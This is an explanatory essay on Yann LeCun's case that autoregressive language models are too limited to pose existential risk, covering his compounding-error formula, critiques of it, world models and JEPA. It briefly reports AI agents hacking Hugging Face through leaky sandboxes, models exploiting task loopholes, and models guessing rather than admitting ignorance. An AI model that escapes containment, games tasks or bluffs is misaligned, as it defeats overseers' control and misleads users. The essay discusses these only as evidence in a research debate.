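# Yann LeCun's view that autoregressive language models are too limited to pose an existential risk

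## What does LeCun claim about language models and existential risk?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and one of the three researchers whom journalists call the "godfathers" of modern AI. Since 2023 he has argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot lead to human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the range of tasks they can do. He also dismisses the idea that AI poses an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. He often makes these claims together, but they are separate, because another kind of AI could be dangerous even if LLMs are as limited as he thinks.

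LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s. It recognises images by passing the same small pattern detectors over every part of a picture, and it still runs in phone cameras and driver-assistance systems (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's counterpart to the Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who now warn the public about AI. The three won it for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

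In November 2025, LeCun told Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, that he was leaving his job as the company's chief AI scientist after 12 years there. He is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised over $1 billion to build world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A world model, in his sense, predicts the state that would follow if an imagined action were taken in a given state of the world.

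So LeCun has a financial stake in this dispute. If LLMs do reach human-level AI, his company loses much of its reason to exist, because it was founded on the bet that they won't. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that he was forecasting a "big bubble explosion" among AI labs while raising a billion dollars for his own alternative. LeCun says the people he criticises have a stake too. In an interview about job losses, reported by Angelo (2026) in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, he argued that company heads "have a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. His own interests were different while he was at Meta, which gave its Llama models away. He told Fridman in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a 2024 podcast interview, that the concentration of power in a few firms with closed models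 worried him more than any other danger from AI.

### How an autoregressive language model works

LeCun criticizes the way autoregressive LLMs produce text. These models generate one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from all the tokens before it, including those they have just generated.

Developers first train a neural network on an enormous quantity of text by having it predict each token from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to give the actual next tokens a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

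To write, the trained network starts from a prompt, such as "The bridge was closed because of". It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, perhaps 30% for "flooding", 20% for "high", 15% for "repairs" and almost zero for "although" (the numbers are made up). The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If it draws "high", it adds that to the text and runs the network again on the longer string, and "winds" becomes the likely continuation. Whatever comes next has to fit a closure caused by the weather, although no step in the procedure set that topic in advance.

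Autoregressive prediction depends on a finite vocabulary. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that a computer can list a probability for every possible next word but not for every possible next hundred words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 candidates for the next token and about 10^470 for the next hundred. Predicting one token at a time avoids this problem for text. Video has no such vocabulary, which is one of LeCun's main reasons for wanting a different design.

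Commercial chatbots get further training. People rate the model's answers, or a computer checks its programs and proofs, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some systems also generate many candidate chains of reasoning and use a second network to choose among them. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun described these systems as "no longer pure LLMs". By his definition, then, a success by such a system may not count as a success for LLMs.

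### His position from 2022 to 2026

LeCun proposed his alternative to language models before he was arguing much in public about risk. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, he sketched a design for human-level AI in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of the position paper he released that year. The design has six modules. The most important is a world model, which he proposed to build with JEPA, an architecture that predicts an abstract representation of missing or future data rather than the data itself. Another module computes a cost, part of which is hard-wired so that training cannot alter it. This part registers such things as damage to the agent and breaches of fixed behavioural rules. LeCun later offered the hard-wired cost as an answer to fears about AI, but the preview does not mention extinction, and the cost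 serves there partly as a stand-in for basic drives like pain and hunger.

Fears of existential risk from AI became news in 2023, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about them. At a press event in Paris that June, LeCun called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. Later that month he took part in the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. His interview with Griffiths (2023) before the debate remains the best short statement of his case. In it he predicted that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years, by the middle of 2028, because more controllable systems would have replaced them. In slides for a talk at MIT in July, LeCun (2023) called the replacement "objective-driven AI", a system that chooses its actions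 by searching for those whose predicted results best satisfy set objectives.

LeCun criticized LLMs most harshly in early 2024. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at the University of Washington, LeCun (2024) called them "doomed", based on a short formula for how errors accumulate, and said that only a major redesign could fix the problem. Two days after the lecture, in an interview with TIME, he again rejected the claim of existential risk as "preposterous".

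The break with Meta followed in 2025. LeCun said at VivaTech, a Paris trade fair, in June 2026 that Zuckerberg had set up a new unit that drew LeCun's research lab into short-term product goals, and that there was talk of restricting what its scientists could publish. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports this and his charge that companies like Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. At the same fair, he attacked the US government for blocking foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. He summarized his position as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

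His other statements from 2026 mostly repeat his earlier view. In January he warned in a New York Times interview that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to a summary by NYU (2026). In April, at Brown, he called the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In Seoul on 12 October he said that AI taking over the world is science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

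LeCun's core position has hardly changed. He argues that LLMs are the wrong approach, that progress will be gradual, and that making AI safe is ordinary engineering. He has also kept the same analogy. In 2023 he compared safe AI to safe turbojets, and in Seoul he said that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet.

He now credits LLMs with more abilities than he once did, though. His January 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things LLMs are not good for. By June 2026 he was calling them superhuman at translation and some coding. In Seoul he said today's AI replays knowledge humans have already accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software.

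He has also softened his view on whether anyone can control LLMs. In 2023 he called them "intrinsically unsafe", and in the 2024 slides he called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. This is much milder than calling LLMs "doomed", but it isn't quite a reversal, since a model that refuses dangerous questions may still be hard to control in other ways.

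### The argument in four premises

LeCun has never set out his case against existential risk as a formal argument. It is scattered over talks, slides and interviews, and anyone who wants to test it has to put it together first. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. Scaling up autoregressive LLMs will not produce human-level AI.
2. Systems well below human level cannot threaten humanity's existence.
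3. Human-level AI needs an architecture that nobody has invented yet, and it will arrive gradually.
4. People can build that architecture to be safe, because intelligence brings no wish to dominate and designers can fix the system's objectives.

LeCun has argued the claim about scaling more than the others. He told Fridman that intelligent behaviour takes four abilities (understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning) and that LLMs have none of them, or have them only in a very primitive form. In his view, an LLM answers automatically, without thinking, like a distracted person answering an easy question. He often says that a house cat plans better. He thinks more text won't help because language carries too little information about the world for any system to learn how the world works from words alone. He grants that LLMs are useful and that an industry of applications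 can grow up around them.

LeCun mostly takes for granted that weak systems can't endanger humanity. He said in Seoul that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity. In 2023 he told Griffiths that it was hard enough to keep a top AI system running for an hour without a crash, so there was little prospect of one taking over the world soon. When Fridman asked about people using LLMs to make biological or chemical weapons, LeCun replied that a model adds little to a search engine and a library, and that the difficult part is the laboratory work. He has been similarly unworried by recent incidents with AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked of them. He blamed the "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should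 have contained them. But he sounded less relaxed at Brown in April, when he said that a system that acts without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

LeCun also expects human-level AI to arrive gradually. "It's not going to be an event," he told Fridman. He expects researchers to build something with the intelligence of a cat or a parrot first, then work upwards, adding safeguards at each stage. In 2024 he thought this would take at least a decade and probably much longer. In April 2026 he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path. Gradual progress matters to his case because it leaves time to find mistakes while the systems are still weak. He also expects new ideas to spread quickly between companies, so no system will get far ahead of the rest and well-behaved AIs will be able to police a rogue one.

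LeCun's last premise is that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He argues that humans, baboons and wolves seek dominance because evolution built that urge into social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans lack it despite being nearly as clever as people. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he gave this as his main difference with Hinton and added that the smartest humans are mostly not the ones who want to lead. Perrigo, the interviewer, objected that people with an urge to dominate do end up in power. LeCun answered that the urge comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine would have it only if somebody put it there.

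LeCun would instead use guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms in the system's objectives that penalise unsafe predicted states. He told Griffiths that nobody had built such a system, "so we don't know if it works". He told Fridman that there would be no mathematical proof of safety, only a long process of correcting guardrails that turn out to be wrong. If safety proves impossible, he expects people to abandon the effort, as they abandoned nuclear-powered cars in the 1950s.

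LeCun dismisses existential risk from AI in general, and the limits of LLMs alone can't justify that. If scaling will never get LLMs to human level, and anything well below human level is harmless, then LLMs don't threaten humanity's existence, however large they get, but other kinds of AI still might. LeCun can't argue that machines will always be less intelligent than people, because he doesn't believe it. His 2024 slides state that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains and that humanity should welcome this, and he told Manyika there was "no question" in his mind that they would at least match it. For those future machines, his case depends entirely on their arriving gradually and being designed safely.

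LeCun designed his safety proposal for objective-driven systems, and it does not cover LLMs. He told Griffiths in 2023 that he did not believe scaling would take autoregressive LLMs to human-level intelligence, but that if it did, the result would be intrinsically unsafe. So if he is wrong about scaling, he has already conceded much of what Hinton and Bengio are worried about.

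## Does generating text one token at a time doom language models?

LeCun's one-slide argument that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed" is about mistakes in long answers. He uses it to support his claim that scaling these models up will never produce human-level AI.

### The formula for compounding errors

Imagine all the answers a model could write as a tree that branches at every token. Correct answers occupy only part of the tree. In his January 2024 slides, LeCun supposed that each new token has a probability e of taking the model out of that part. The model is still on a correct path after one token with probability 1 − e, after two tokens with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and after n tokens with probability

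P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.01, a 10-token answer is correct 90% of the time, a 100-token answer 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never. Making the model more accurate delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. The chance of a correct answer falls to one half at a length of ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e), which is about 69 tokens for e = 0.01 and 693 for e = 0.001. LeCun concluded that nobody can make such models factual or controllable without a major redesign.

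Even if LeCun's formula is right, it sets no fixed limit on length, because developers can raise the limit by making e smaller. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step looks tiny on a test of short questions but lets a model finish tasks ten times as long. The research group METR had found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. Sinha and colleagues showed that this growth is compatible with ever smaller gains in accuracy per step.

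*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions that would have to hold for the formula to describe real models: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model that has gone wrong never gets back on track. LeCun has publicly qualified only the assumption of independence. He told Fridman in 2024 that it was "a very strong assumption", and he added "assuming independence of errors" to the formula in a later set of slides, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025).

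LeCun's multiplication doesn't require errors to be independent, as long as e is the chance of going wrong at a token when everything before it was right. Majumdar (2026) proves a version of this in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. If e never drops below some fixed level, and later tokens never undo an earlier mistake, the probability of an acceptable answer shrinks at least exponentially with length. LeCun's argument therefore depends on these two assumptions.

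LeCun argues that e can't be brought close to zero for every prompt. When Fridman suggested that the training text, being mostly true, might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun replied that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining prompts are far too numerous to cover. He said that replacing a few words of a question with their equivalents in another language could turn a good answer into nonsense. In his view the model ends up as "a giant lookup table". The Decoder reported that Adam Brown, who debated him, pointed to Math Olympiad problems that models had solved although the problems were not in the training data. A lookup table could not have solved them, but this doesn't show that the models are reliable on every unusual prompt.

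Another reply is that some tokens matter much more than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as a text goes on. Concentrating the errors in a few tokens changes little by itself. If an average error rate of 1% falls entirely on 9 tokens in every 100, each of those 9 is wrong 11% of the time, and a 100-token answer is right about 35% of the time, compared with about 37% if the errors are spread evenly. Accuracy falls more slowly with length only if the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

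### What changes when a model can recover

The assumption that models never recover from errors is much harder to defend. A model can make a mistake in a calculation, correct it and finish with the right answer. In the online discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, one participant objected that reasoning step by step raises the chance of a correct final answer, so the probability of error can't simply go up with every token.

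Miranda proposes a simple model of recovery. At each step, a system that is on track goes off with probability e, and a system that is off track gets back with probability r. Call the long-run share of time on track s. It settles where departures balance returns:

s × e = (1 − s) × r, so s = r/(r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the system is on track 91% of the time, however long the task lasts. With r = 0, that share falls to zero, as in LeCun's formula. Miranda suggested testing which model fits real systems better, but reported no results.

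The 91% is the chance that the work is correct at a given moment, which is what matters when a system can repair its mistakes. The chance of completing a task without making any errors still shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. An agent writing software can run the tests and fix what fails, and a model writing a formal proof can have a computer check each step. But an agent that has wired money to the wrong account may not be able to get it back, and LeCun's formula is roughly right for actions like that. Recovery also fails when nothing reveals the mistake, as when a model invents a citation and nobody looks it up.

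Majumdar makes a similar distinction. In computer code, most tokens depend on others nearby, so an error tends to stay local and a checker can catch it early. In a poem, rhyme, theme and tone tie distant words together, so one early mistake can spoil the whole poem, and nobody can judge the result from the first half. Majumdar proves that a checker that corrects mistakes along the way, if one exists, can slow the decay.

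Majumdar also finds a limit that doesn't depend on generating tokens in order. Every task has a "reliability ceiling", the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the input resolves. If a user asks for a story and has a particular one in mind, the prompt doesn't contain enough information to identify it. The ceiling is 100% for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs. Developers can raise it for factual questions by giving the model more documents, but for creative writing they can't fully close the gap to 100%. The ceiling limits what scaling can achieve, but it applies to every architecture, including any that LeCun might build, and it is mildest where people can check the answers.

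### Measuring errors on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors build up when a task requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. With a steady error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for that to happen.

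So the error rate was rising as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers made a chosen share of the model's earlier answers in the conversation history wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as they added more errors. They call this self-conditioning: the model is trained to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, so after a history of mistakes it tends to make more. Larger models could sustain the task for more turns, and with an error-free history the largest, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. LeCun's formula can therefore be too optimistic for models that answer immediately.

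The result was very different for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate tokens before they answer. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task rather than just continue the text, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the context may have helped. Telling an ordinary model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

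The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Without intermediate reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant and its errors were final, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is much simpler than real work, where an agent has many possible actions and may not know the right plan. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their test is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Still, these are autoregressive models, and they improved by writing more tokens, which by LeCun's formula should have made them less accurate.

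### The fixed amount of computation per token

LeCun's second argument against LLMs is about computation rather than errors. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation for every token. He told Fridman that this is true whether a question is easy, hard or impossible to answer. People, by contrast, think longer about harder problems.

LeCun is right that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and the failure of large models after six additions shows that this limit matters. But he also told Fridman that total computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer, so a model can do more computation by writing more tokens. A reasoning model can write ten tokens of working for an easy question and ten thousand for a hard one. Each token of working also becomes input for the next, so the model can carry intermediate results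 through far more steps of computation than it has layers.

LeCun anticipated this reply. He told Fridman that systems that reason by generating many candidate texts and selecting the best are "incredibly wasteful". He would have a system hold its answer as a set of continuous numbers, adjust them step by step to improve a score, and turn the result into words only at the end. That may well be more efficient, but a wasteful method can still reach the answer, and the waste matters less if computing power keeps getting cheaper. His argument gives companies a reason to look for something better than LLMs, but it doesn't show that LLMs must fail.

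### Do reasoning models still count as what he called doomed?

LeCun could reply that he wasn't criticising the systems that don't fit his formula. His remark to Manyika about systems that are no longer "pure" LLMs suggests this, and the distinction is fair for systems that search among candidate answers. But it doesn't cover every reasoning model. The programmer who blogs as antirez objected that DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model whose design is public, is purely autoregressive and does the same next-token prediction that critics had dismissed. Its developers changed how they trained it, but it still produces text one token at a time.

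The strongest models of 2026 are harder to classify, because their developers keep the designs secret and may combine a model with search, tools and checkers. LeCun's argument is much weaker whether or not these systems count as autoregressive LLMs. If they do, producing one token at a time has not stopped them from doing long and difficult work. If they don't, his formula applies to a bare model that answers at once and never checks anything, and the leading companies are no longer trying to build on that kind of model.

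The same ambiguity affects his bet that autoregressive LLMs would disappear by the middle of 2028, which has a year and a half left. He told Griffiths that their replacements could reason and perhaps plan. If he counts reasoning models as the replacement, he can claim to have been partly right. But he looks likely to lose if his words are taken literally. In April 2026 he was still urging fellow scientists who want human-level AI not to work on LLMs (LeCun, 2026, *World Models*), which suggests that LLMs were not disappearing.

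### His list of weaknesses in 2026

Of the claims about weaknesses in LeCun's January 2024 slides, the one about mathematics has held up worst. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such proofs. For comparison, LeCun's formula gives a 5,000-token proof a 0.7% chance of being right even if only one token in a thousand goes wrong.

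In November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). His reply to Wang is reasonable, but it moves the argument from mathematics to the physical world.

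Mathematics may also make these systems look more capable than they are at other work. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls it the best possible case for AI agents, because a theorem is already an exact specification and it is very hard to get a false proof past the proof-checking program Lean. In most jobs, writing down exactly what counts as success takes a lot of work, and Kruer argues that models tend to fail or exploit loopholes when a task differs even slightly from those in their training. In the recovery model, mathematics has an unusually high r. Even so, people do some of the checking. The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models to find its flaws and then reading it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as proof, because different models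 tend to make related errors.

The evidence on planning and tool use is more mixed. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents that fail more than half the time are unreliable, so LeCun's worry about long tasks has some basis. But the success rate doubled in seven months, which suggests that the method has not reached its limit.

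Factual accuracy remains the strongest item on LeCun's list. In autumn 2026, the firm Artificial Analysis tested how often models guessed instead of admitting they didn't know, on questions they failed to answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. A model can lower its rate by declining to answer, so a low rate doesn't mean it knows more. But such a wide spread suggests that training has a large effect on how often models guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues on theoretical grounds that models invent facts where their training data doesn't let them tell valid statements from invalid ones, and that later training makes this worse because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. The paper's proposed remedy is to give a point for a correct answer, nothing for an admission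 of ignorance and a negative score for an error, which would change how developers score models but not the architecture.

### Compounding errors in his own design

LeCun's September 2025 lecture still included the "doomed" slide, but his April 2026 lecture at Brown did not. That doesn't prove he has abandoned the argument. In the Brown slides, he acknowledges that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but emphasizes its failures with housework, driving and video. He still describes LLM-based agents as doing "no reasoning".

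The Brown slides also state that LeCun's own planner applies its world model "auto-regressively in representation space". The planner predicts the state that would follow an action, feeds that prediction back in to predict the next state, and so on. It works with abstract descriptions rather than words, but an early error can still distort every later prediction, as it can in an LLM.

LeCun has two ways to limit the damage from prediction errors. His 2025 slides compare the planner to model-predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, observes the result and plans again, which gives it a chance to recover from errors. He also wants higher levels of the system to predict in coarser and longer steps, so that a long plan needs fewer of them. Both methods are sensible, but an LLM agent can use them too. It can look at the result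 of an action before choosing the next one, and it can break a long job into a few large steps.

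## Do language models lack a model of the world, and does JEPA supply one?

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is a comparison with cats. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, resigned and warned that the world urgently needed to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied on X that researchers first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". That October he told the Wall Street Journal that cats have a model of the physical world, memory, and the ability to reason and plan, all of which he finds missing in today's AI. In the same interview he called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S."

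In the 2026 version of his argument, LeCun grants AI's successes in code and mathematics. At Brown, he asked why such AI still can't clear a dinner table, or learn to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old can. He also asked where his household robot was, and his "Level-5" car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Things that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

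The paradox makes it hard to say whether a cat is smarter than a chatbot, because each is much better than the other at some tasks. In his Brown slides, LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training. By that definition, OpenAI's model showed intelligence when it solved open mathematical problems from a single prompt, and a cat shows it when it works out a route to the top of a wardrobe. So the comparison works best as a claim about the physical world.

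Persistent memory is the easiest of the four abilities to add to an LLM. The model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but an agent can save notes to a file and read them back later. A model of the physical world is harder to add, and LeCun thinks it can't be learned from text.

### How much data a child sees

LeCun supports this with a sum. In the Brown slides, a typical LLM trains on 3 × 10^13 tokens of about 3 bytes each, and a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours with 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 1 byte a second:

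LLM: 3 × 10^13 × 3 = 0.9 × 10^14 bytes

Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 1 = about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

So the child has seen about a quarter more data than the LLM, which would take a person 400,000 years to read.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. In slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun assumed 10 bytes a second per fibre and a smaller body of text, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the LLM. He has since cut his estimate for the nerve by a factor of ten, while the text has grown more than fourfold. If developers doubled the text, the LLM would have seen more data than the child.

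Bytes also don't measure information. One second of looking at a living room is almost identical to the next, so most of what reaches the brain is repetition. LeCun replied to this objection on X in 2024 that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a system can learn to predict data only if the data has some structure. He's right that repetition has some value, but the thousandth hour in the same room surely teaches a child less than the first. Children born blind also learn that objects are solid and fall when dropped, without any of the visual data in the calculation.

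The comparison is also dated because many current models train on images and video as well as text. LeCun's better point is that text, as a kind of data, rarely includes what every reader already knows, such as how a full cup behaves when somebody tilts it.

### What language models represent

When LeCun says that LLMs lack a world model, he could mean that they have no internal representation of the things their text describes. He could also mean that they have no dedicated part that predicts the result of an action in a given state. The evidence on the two claims is very different.

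Researchers test for internal representations with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. In the best-known experiment, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on Othello games written as lists of moves. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. A probe could still predict the state of each square from the model's activity with an error rate under 2%, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity to flip a piece in this representation, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that its predictions depended on the representation.

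Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in an ordinary language model, Llama 2, in 2023. A simple linear probe could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activity as it processed their names.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that such representations can be fragile. In 2024 they trained a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Nearly every turn it generated was legal, but when they reconstructed the map its routes implied, they found streets that don't exist. Closing 1% of the streets cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. In 2025 they trained another model that predicted the orbits of planets well. After they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied a law of gravity that differed from Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

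These were small models trained on a single kind of data, so the results don't transfer directly to a commercial chatbot. The taxi model also did better when the researchers trained it on random routes instead of sensible ones, which suggests the data was part of the problem. But the experiments rule out the claim that next-token prediction can't produce any representation of the world. LeCun's 2024 slides use the more defensible phrase "limited world model".

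LeCun's argument is stronger when it concerns action. In his Brown slides, he describes LLM-based agents as having no way to imagine the effects of their actions. This is accurate about the architecture, since an LLM has no separate module that predicts what an action will do. But it overstates the limits on behaviour, because a reasoning model can write down a possible action, its predicted result and a reason to try something else.

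This can work well in words, but it is much less reliable when the answer depends on images or video. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models, which take images as well as text, estimate physical quantities from more than 3,300 pairs of video and text. The models relied more on facts memorised in training than on the video. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) let such models practise in a simulated environment in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* The models improved at the task they practised but did not reliably carry the skill over to related tasks, even ones that looked similar and obeyed the same physical principles.

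### How JEPA works

JEPA is LeCun's proposal for learning what text leaves out. The video version, V-JEPA, learns by filling in missing parts of a clip:

1. The training program blanks out blocks of the video.
2. One network, the context encoder, turns the visible part into a representation, which is a long list of numbers.
3. A second network, the target encoder, turns the full video into a representation.
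4. A predictor takes the context encoder's output and the positions of the blanks, and guesses the target encoder's numbers for the missing blocks.
5. The program measures the distance between the guess and the target, and adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

A model that predicts pixels has to guess where every leaf on a tree will be. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) explains that a JEPA can leave such details out of its representation and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object.

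This freedom allows a failure that researchers call collapse. If both encoders gave the same numbers for every video, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. V-JEPA avoids this by setting the target encoder's internal numbers to a slow-moving average of the context encoder's, instead of training them directly. Training therefore can't simply adjust the targets to make them easier to predict. In his 2024 slides, LeCun admits of this family of methods that "we don't completely understand why it works".

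Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, use a more principled method. They train one encoder and add a penalty to the prediction error:

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The penalty is small when the representations of many images together form a bell curve in every direction. The program checks this along 1,024 random directions. A collapsed encoder would produce a single spike and therefore a large penalty. Developers tune only one setting, λ, while the closest earlier method had six.

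### Planning with a JEPA

The basic V-JEPA predicts the missing parts of a video but can't take actions into account, so it isn't yet a world model in LeCun's sense. Assran and colleagues added the ability to account for actions to V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than a million hours of internet video. They froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of footage from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements.

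To use the model, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The planner samples many random sequences of movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and measures that representation's distance from the goal's. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones close to them, and repeats this several times. The robot makes only the first movement before replanning.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. The arm moved to within 4 cm of a target position. It picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of attempts, compared with 15% for Octo, a model trained to imitate more than a million human demonstrations. It grasped a box in only 25% of attempts. A planner built on Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, took about four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. That supports LeCun's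 claim that predicting every detail of a scene is wasteful.

These are still simple tasks, and people did part of the planning. For picking up and placing an object, the researchers gave the robot pictures of two intermediate goals, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, and switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. LeCun wants a system that finds such subgoals on its own. The robot was also sensitive to the camera's position.

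LeWorldModel is far smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks: pushing a block into position, moving a cube with a robot arm, travelling between two rooms and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. On the block task, its success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the closest earlier JEPA. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that LeWorldModel's prediction errors accumulate over longer plans.

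JEPA may also become a component of the systems LeCun wants to replace. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) adds V-JEPA 2's representations to vision-language-action models, which control robots by turning images and instructions into movements. In its tests, these representations tracked the positions of the robot arm and nearby objects more precisely than those of two widely used image encoders.

### Does JEPA understand physics?

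Psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measuring how long they stare. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), another paper LeCun co-wrote, adapted the method to V-JEPA. The researchers showed the model pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and used its prediction error as a measure of surprise. Against a chance rate of 50%, V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on a test called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Two multimodal LLMs, which answered a written question about each pair, scored close to chance, as did a model that predicts pixels.

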